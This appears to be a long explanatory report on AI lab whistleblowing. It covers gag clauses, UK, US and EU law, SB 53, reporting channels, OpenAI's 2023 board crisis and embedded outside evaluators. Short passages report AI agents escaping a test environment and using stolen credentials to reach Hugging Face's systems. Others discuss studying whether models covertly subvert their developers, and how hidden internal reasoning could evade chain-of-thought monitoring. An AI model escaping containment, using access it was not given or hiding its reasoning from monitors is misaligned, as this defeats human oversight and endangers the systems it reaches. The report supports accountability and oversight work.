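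The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause, which came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and contained no exemption for protected disclosures. He said he had raised the problem in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

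After Liguori's interview, DeepMind staff in Britain checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees, who would speak only anonymously. One said that the public deserves to know about AI's harms and often finds out only when staff speak out, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

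On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and removed the part that applied after they leave. New hires therefore still can't disparage Google while they work there. Existing staff keep the old contract, along with the executive's assurance. They asked Google to amend their contracts too, which would give them legal certainty, but Google did not say in its statement whether it would.

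Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, English courts can stop a company from going back on a promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on it. But the company can often withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and a former employee would have to prove what an executive wrote on an internal platform she can no longer open. A letter amending the contract would avoid both problems.

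### What the law cancels

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The rest of the term stays in force. The law thus supplies the exemption that Kirsch found missing, even if the contract doesn't mention it. To be protected, a disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety or another listed failure. A statement that Google should not sell AI to armies probably falls outside the section, because it is an opinion about a lawful business. Disclosures to the press also have to meet stricter conditions than disclosures to a regulator.

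Parliament has recently added protections for particular groups. Since October 2025, a confidentiality agreement can't stop victims of crime from talking to the police, lawyers or support services. The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes a wider ban on terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, which takes effect through later regulations. Neither protection would help someone who thinks her employer is training an AI model too quickly.

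In the United States, the rules on confidentiality terms depend on whom the employee wants to tell. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the Commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Commission doesn't have to show that the threat stopped anyone. Its first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering firm KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing the investigations without its lawyers' approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the Commission knew of nobody the warning had stopped from contacting it. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 over severance agreements that made departing employees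 give up whistleblower awards.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The rule would help someone who thought a lab had misled investors about safety, but she might have nothing to report to the Commission if the lab had told investors everything and the model was still dangerous.

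Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board decided that an employer breaks that law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Relying on the decision is risky, because the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on it in February 2025 and the Board often reverses itself when its political majority changes. The law also doesn't cover managers, and it may not protect a warning about what a model might do to the public, because that isn't clearly about working conditions.

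OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, which allows non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements with conditions. Since 2022, the agreement must state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts at work, such as harassment or discrimination, and the employer must give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. A week normally contains five business days, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline was close to the legal minimum. A newer state law, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier labs to use a contract to stop staff who manage the most serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to a manager with power to act. It doesn't protect talking to a newspaper, and it doesn't cover most lab employees, because they don't manage those risks.

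### Why a void clause still silences people

Contract terms can affect people even when they are unenforceable. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of 11,500 American workers to study non-compete clauses, which forbid someone to join a rival. Some states, including California, don't enforce these clauses. Even in those states, workers who had signed one were less likely to change jobs, and often gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Their beliefs about whether the employer would sue mattered a good deal. The study is observational, and moving to a rival is a different act from criticising an old employer. But workers have the same trouble finding out whether a non-compete or a non-disparagement clause is valid.

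A small chance of enforcement can be enough to keep someone quiet. Suppose someone with the same finances as Kokotajlo had signed, and thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would take her $2 million if she gave a critical interview. Her expected loss would be $100,000, more than a quarter of everything else her family owned, while most of the benefit of the interview would go to strangers. A lawyer might tell her that the clause was probably void, but her 5% estimate may already account for that. The company usually loses nothing by leaving a void term in its contracts, because a court would strike out the void part and keep the rest.

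One of the DeepMind employees concluded that if Google can't enforce the clause, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". A lawyer may instead have copied the clause from a template and nobody reread it, but staff would have the same reason to be afraid.

Some people also keep a promise because they made it, even if a court would not enforce it. Rationalist norms about secrecy encourage this, and labs have hired many people who hold those norms. A void clause will therefore keep scrupulous employees quiet for longer than employees who never took it seriously.

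It is hard to say how much DeepMind's clause alone kept staff quiet. Kirsch wrote in a post that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts forbade them to criticise Google in public. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes the post alongside Google's reply that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Some employees found the clause only after Liguori had spoken, so it can't have kept them quiet before then. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* relays an interview in which Liguori described a broader fear, one that deleting the clause would not remove: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak".

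Liguori broke the clause knowing that Google might take legal action, and in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) she urged others to do the same. She argued that the boundaries people perceive are not the real ones. Her own case supports her, since within ten days of her interview Google promised not to enforce the clause. Her advice is less useful to someone whose visa or unvested shares depend on Google, because the promise covers only people who have left.

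### A carve-out in plain words

Many contracts forbid nearly everything and only later permit what the law requires. A better contract would start with a sentence such as "You may criticise this company, during your employment and afterwards, and nothing you have signed prevents it." It would then list what the employee must keep secret, such as source code, model weights, unrepaired security flaws, other people's personal data, and technical details that would help someone cause mass harm. She could still take these to a regulator, the police or her own lawyer, without asking the company or telling it afterwards. A 2016 American statute already gives some of this protection to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

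The freedom to criticise a company is of little use to someone whose evidence is confidential. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI's dangers. They asked companies to end bans on criticism over risk, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies can fairly object that the employee would decide whether those channels had failed, and that a mistake could permanently expose a secret. A narrower protection would let employees say publicly that they have reported a serious risk, to whom, and whether anyone has answered, without describing the technical details.

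The carve-out should also let the employee show the agreement to anyone and ensure that criticizing the company never makes her lose anything she has already earned, including the chance to sell shares when her colleagues can. If the company still wants to buy silence in a particular settlement, the clause should be mutual, expire after a year or two, exclude safety and legal concerns, and let both sides disclose that it exists. She should have at least 21 days to decide whether to sign, as federal law already gives American workers aged 40 or over when an employer asks them to waive age-discrimination claims.

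The company should send the same terms to everyone who signed an older version, including people who left years ago. It could also test the draft by asking a few employees with no legal training whether it lets them post that the company is moving too fast, tell a journalist that a safety team has closed, or show a regulator a test result. If they can't answer from the text alone, the lawyers should rewrite it.

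## Raising a formal concern with managers, boards and regulators

An employee raises a formal concern when she reports a problem, usually in writing, to someone whose job is to deal with it. Concerns tend to go first to her manager, then to an internal reporting channel, the board, a regulator and finally the press. Later recipients depend less on the people she is complaining about, but they usually know less about the technology. The law protects reports to the press only under strict conditions.

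Most whistleblower laws let an employee go straight to a regulator without going through managers or the board, but most people raise their concerns internally first. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post on LessWrong, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to settle the matter within their organisations. The share among everyone who reports a concern is probably higher, because people whose internal reports succeeded had no reason to go to the Commission.

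### Telling a manager

A manager can sometimes fix the problem the same day, but usually doesn't have to reply formally. It still helps for the employee to write the concern down, with the date, the facts and the harm she expects. In Britain, and for some lab staff in California, telling a manager can already count as a protected disclosure. If the company later punishes her, she will need to show that it knew about her report.

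Managers often agree with a concern, but nothing happens. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on the control of superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities for "quite some time". *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Neither man was alleging a crime, so an ordinary whistleblower law would have done little to help them.

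A company may also punish an employee who objects, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it has. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation, and that this is a warning to everyone still at the company.

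California's SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for staff who manage the most serious safety risks. An employee it covers has to show only that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter "clear and convincing evidence" standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge deciding whether to reinstate her temporarily must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. These rules wouldn't have helped Beiermeister with her objection to erotica, because SB 53 covers catastrophic risks.

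### Internal channels

An internal channel lets employees take a concern to someone outside their chain of command. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) lists managers, human resources, the legal team and an Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports. Its successor, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers anything that might break the law or company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. Employees can therefore report a danger without identifying a broken rule.

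Who receives a report matters as much as what it may cover. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if an employee sued. Lawyers are used to keeping secrets and know what the law requires, but their client is the company. An employee who forgets this may tell them things they later use against her.

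California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let covered staff report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person every month on the status of the investigation and any action taken. To do this without learning the person's name, the company needs a two-way messaging system, such as a web page the person can reopen with a case number and password. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

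In the European Union, companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. British law generally doesn't require employers to have a reporting channel or to respond to reports.

Colleagues may guess who wrote an anonymous report, as they can with anonymous polls in small teams. The more strictly a company applies need-to-know rules, the easier it is to identify whoever reports a problem in a secret project.

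### How outsiders rate the labs' policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scores the companies' whistleblowing policies against 29 criteria, most drawn from international standards. The table compares overall scores from its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026), followed by some of the 2026 criteria. The maximum score is 10.

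| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, July 2025 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Anonymous reporting with replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate route for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety reports exempt from NDAs | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the press as a last resort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
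| Tracking what happens to reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five other companies in the 2026 index, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored 1.0 or less. The institute graded published documents and companies' answers to a survey, and gave 0 where it found no information. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore comes from companies disclosing more. A zero may also mean only that a policy doesn't mention something. For example, Anthropic scored 0 for timely feedback, but SB 53 requires it to update covered staff every month.

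The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their policies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the January version of OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Six months later the institute ranked it third. Anthropic had issued a new version of its own policy in March, but the ranking also depends on how the institute weights its criteria. It averages scores for five groups of criteria, one of which covers reports about AI safety. Without that group, OpenAI comes first with about 5.3, ahead of Google with 4.8 and Anthropic with 4.5. Anthropic's policy is mainly for reports that the company has broken its own safety framework, so it scores well on AI safety and poorly on general procedure. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed comments on the 2024 policy, and has some stake in the success of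 the new one.

The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which the article doesn't name, sent a cease-and-desist letter. It's hard to see how a policy that explains where to send a report could contain a trade secret, though the report itself might. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law.

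A good policy may also not reflect how a company behaves. Meta's scores were reasonable, but the institute noted that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. An arbitrator had barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach.

### The board: OpenAI in November 2023

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so it is the natural place for an employee to take a complaint about him. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. They don't generally owe the employee a reply, and they can act on her report only if enough of the company will accept their decision.

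OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors, who ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Later reporting, which Transformer summarised in May 2024, suggested that he had made one director falsely believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted a third, Helen Toner, removed. Toner said on a podcast that month that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

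Much of the evidence came from executives. Ilya Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director. Press reports mentioned his list of 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. He testified about his role in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the transcript became public a few weeks later. The three directors who didn't work for OpenAI had asked him to write a memo, which was 52 pages long and opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand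 knowledge.

Murati also testified by video at the 2026 trial, saying that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board. Altman testified that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whether Murati or Altman was right.

Altman had given other answers outside court. In March 2024 he apologised for not treating a director he believed was harming OpenAI with "more grace and care". In January 2025 he called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. In these statements he conceded that he had behaved badly towards the board, but not that he had deceived it.

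The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

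The letter shows that the staff would not accept the decision, but not whether the charge against Altman was true. Most of the signatories had not seen the memo. Many expected to sell shares in an offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer might have collapsed without him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the next spring, has said there was pressure to sign. He, Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed, though Leike called on the board to resign. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible, so exit strengthened the majority's voice, as in the game-theoretic model of Clark and the Golders. The few who had complained to the board had no comparable threat to make.

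The directors had good reasons for secrecy, since publishing the memo would have exposed Murati and warning Altman would have given him time to rally support. But the secrecy also worked against them, because when employees asked what Altman had done, the directors had prepared nothing they could show them. A board in this position could choose two or three documented facts to reveal before it acts, and ask its sources to agree to their release. It could also have someone check those facts, since by Sutskever's own account some of his were second-hand.

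The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but not the report. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Anyone with evidence against Altman had to give it openly while he was running the company again and soon after most of the staff had demanded his return. The review may have reached the right conclusion, but it was unlikely to hear from employees who were afraid to speak openly.

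On the day it published the summary, OpenAI also promised an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which it introduced in April 2024 as the Integrity Line. Aschenbrenner says he had already received a formal warning by then for sending the board a memo about weak security, so having a hotline did not necessarily mean staff could safely write to directors.

### Regulators, and whom the law protects

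Unlike a hotline, a regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may lack the expertise to understand a report or the legal power to act on it. American whistleblower law has mostly protected people who report illegal conduct. The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) trace the demand for broader protection of AI whistleblowers to OpenAI's exit papers and to an open letter in which lab employees complained that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

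SB 53 was the first answer from an American state. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. She may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

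- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
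- The company has broken California's rules on frontier AI. These forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and oblige large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

Under the second rule, a company's published promise can make an otherwise lawful practice reportable. If a large lab has promised in its framework to test models before using them internally, and skips the tests, an employee can report this without showing that more than 50 people might be hurt. Because broken promises can be reported, the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less.

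The law doesn't count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about a legal military use gets no help from the first rule. Amendments also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that such late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

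The Attorney General does not have to reply to the employee. He may share her report with other parts of the state or federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but the report is exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, he must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports his office has reviewed.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. The rules protect contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. People can report acts that break the law or defeat its purpose, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, many practices that are legal in California could be reportable in the EU. The European Commission's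 AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. Authorities must normally give feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases. Member states apply the rules through their own laws, so the details vary.

British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law. She can tell her employer. She can also tell a regulator on an official list if the subject falls within its remit and she reasonably believes the allegation is substantially true. No regulator on the list is dedicated to frontier AI, so she has to work out whether her worry belongs to the health and safety authority, the data protection authority or neither. In a case about a breach of legal duty, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean probable and not merely possible, so a 5%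 chance that a model will help to kill thousands of people might fail the British test and still be a "foreseeable and material risk" in California.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the same phrase for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe for a report to be protected. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the senator's office, lists reinstatement, back pay and damages among the remedies. Companies could not use a clause signed beforehand to force the dispute into arbitration.

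The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two groups sent the committee's chairman a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

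The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. It has sponsors from both parties, so it could return in the next Congress. Democrats will control the next Senate by 56 to 44, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to investigate AI companies but undecided about how. Congress could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws. Without an exception for whistleblowers, such a law might cancel SB 53's protections.

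### One practice, two people

Suppose a lab tests how well a new model can hack computers in an environment that isn't fully cut off from the internet. No American law forbids this, and the lab has never promised not to do it. A safety engineer, whose job is to assess such risks, and a contractor hired to write the tests both notice the problem. They think the model could get out and attack hospitals. The danger is realistic, since an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both report the problem to a manager and then to a government authority.

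| Where they work | Safety engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California | Protected, if she reasonably believes that the danger meets SB 53's threshold | Not covered by SB 53 |
| New York | Protected, because state law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Usually protected on the same terms |
| Most other American states | Usually unprotected unless the lab has broken a law | Usually unprotected |
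| European Union | Protected, if she reasonably believes that the practice breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Protected on the same terms |
| United Kingdom | Protected, if she reasonably believes that it is likely to endanger someone | Protected if the law counts him as a worker, as it does most agency staff, but not if he runs his own business |
| Anywhere in the US, under the federal bill | Protected, if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected, according to The Legal 500 |

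The last entry in the table needs some caution because the Legal 500 lists independent contractors among those the bill covers, while Sayidali and colleagues describe the inclusion of contractors as an improvement in the defence amendment.

In California the contractor could tell the engineer, who could then report the flaw with the law's protection. He would still be unprotected if the lab worked out where she heard about it and cancelled his contract. He might argue in court that he was really an employee, but he would also have to show that his job was to assess or manage these risks. SB 53 would not protect the engineer either if she feared only that the model would deface a few websites, and she has to judge how serious the harm could be before she knows what the model will do.

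If the lab had promised in its published safety framework to seal off every such test, the engineer could report the broken promise without estimating casualties. So could her colleagues outside safety work, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken the law. Neither law would protect the contractor, even though he might know the test environment best.

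### Going to the press

Journalists don't have to reply to a source and may print something other than what she hoped. European rules, unlike SB 53, protect a disclosure to journalists if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or if the source reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. British law generally expects her to have gone to her employer or a regulator first, unless she has reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. It also requires that she not act for personal gain and that the disclosure be reasonable in the circumstances.

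The 13 signatories of the June 2024 "right to warn" letter asked AI companies to create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets. Their other two requests were an end to bans on criticism over risk and an end to retaliation against people who publish confidential information as a last resort. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

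The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, should use it first. They thought employees should remain free to go to the public until such a process existed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in principle but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He described an unofficial bargain at the labs, under which employees could worry publicly about AI as much as they liked provided they never leaked. If safety researchers claimed a right to publish what they learned, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. An open-ended right to disclose could expose the company's trade secrets and also make people inside it less candid.

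Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that, in her experience, colleagues included her in launch discussions because they wanted to hear serious concerns, even though she might delay the product. Her reply shows that people will invite a critic who can block a launch from inside, but not that they would invite one who might publish their plans, which was Achiam's main worry.

The disagreement is over who decides that the other channels have failed. An employee may misjudge this, but a company can always conclude that its own process worked. A regulator that can receive secrets without publishing them avoids much of this difficulty, and California and the European Union now give some staff access to one. For those staff, the case for leaking confidential details is weaker than it was in 2024, though it has changed much less for Californian contractors.

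Legal protection also can't prevent every kind of pressure. Even if a court orders a company to reinstate someone, other researchers may not want to work with her. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, wrote in 2024 that researchers held back criticism partly because labs could respond informally, such as by being less keen to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

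### Whether anyone uses the channels

Outsiders have very little evidence about how well internal reporting channels work. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored 0 both for measuring the outcomes of reports, their timeliness and any retaliation, and for continuing to watch for retaliation after an investigation ends. The index records no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. This could mean that the company's channel works well or that nobody dares to use it.

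The cases that become public are mostly those that went wrong. Kirsch's protected disclosure at DeepMind, for instance, became known because he said that it had changed nothing. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London, reported a manager for boasting to clients about his sex life, and Google dismissed him for gross misconduct. Google later made her redundant, which she claimed was retaliation. Google attributed the redundancy to an ordinary restructuring, and a tribunal dismissed all her claims. Her case is one of the few in which outsiders can follow a report at a lab's parent company from complaint to judgment, though it did not concern AI safety. A DeepMind engineer has also claimed that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

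Companies could publish far more about their whistleblowing systems without exposing anyone. AIWI says that firms in several industries release regular evaluations of these systems, including outcomes. It also says that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. Publishing the number of reports each lab receives would help to test this. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2023, most of them probably about ordinary workplace matters. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would receive about 80 a year. If it received only five, its managers should ask staff whether they know the channel exists and what they think would happen if they used it.

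## Working with outside evaluators and investigating leaks

A lab that can't publish its evidence can show it to a few outsiders, who examine it and publish their conclusions. This is the idea behind embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't share all the relevant information, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

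An evaluator needs inside facts and frank conversations with staff, since she won't learn from the documents which test a team rushed or which result nobody could explain. The lab wants to limit what she sees and publishes, because she may work with a rival next month and can remember a design without copying a file. Reuters reported, in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that facts a company considers crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. Its source, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said that this leads to disputes and redactions.

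### From approval to redaction

Until recently, OpenAI decided what its evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Evaluators signed NDAs and needed written approval before publishing, which the company said it used to check confidentiality and accuracy. Confidential information included the terms of the agreement and everything an unreleased model produced. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned readers that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

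The labs offered outside evaluators more access after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed independent evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Both companies had also pledged to work with outside assessors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

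Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

| Evaluator and lab | What it studies | What it can see | What it can publish |
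|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that uses rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, and its records | Its findings, after redaction |
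| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Its findings on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

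Letting a company redact an outside evaluator's report is better than requiring its approval to publish. A company with approval rights can block the whole report, and readers may never learn that it existed. If the company can only cut passages, the report still appears, and the evaluator can point out the gaps.

### What the evaluators can see

Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures are off limits. Anthropic excluded architectures because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify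 it. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR's *Updates* records its August disclosure that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which let software use a model, and had later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a lab that shares a secret with METR has to trust METR's security as well as its own.

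But architecture can matter a good deal to safety. Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and people or other programs can read it for signs of bad intentions. A different design might let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. METR can study how much reasoning a finished model writes down. To warn people about a design before training, it would have to know the design, which only Anthropic can decide to share.

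METR has access at Anthropic much like an employee's, while OpenAI gives its assessors the access they need to answer an agreed question. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

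Many safety researchers had expected more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody on the four teams can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a much broader inquiry into a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the alignment part of that proposal. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

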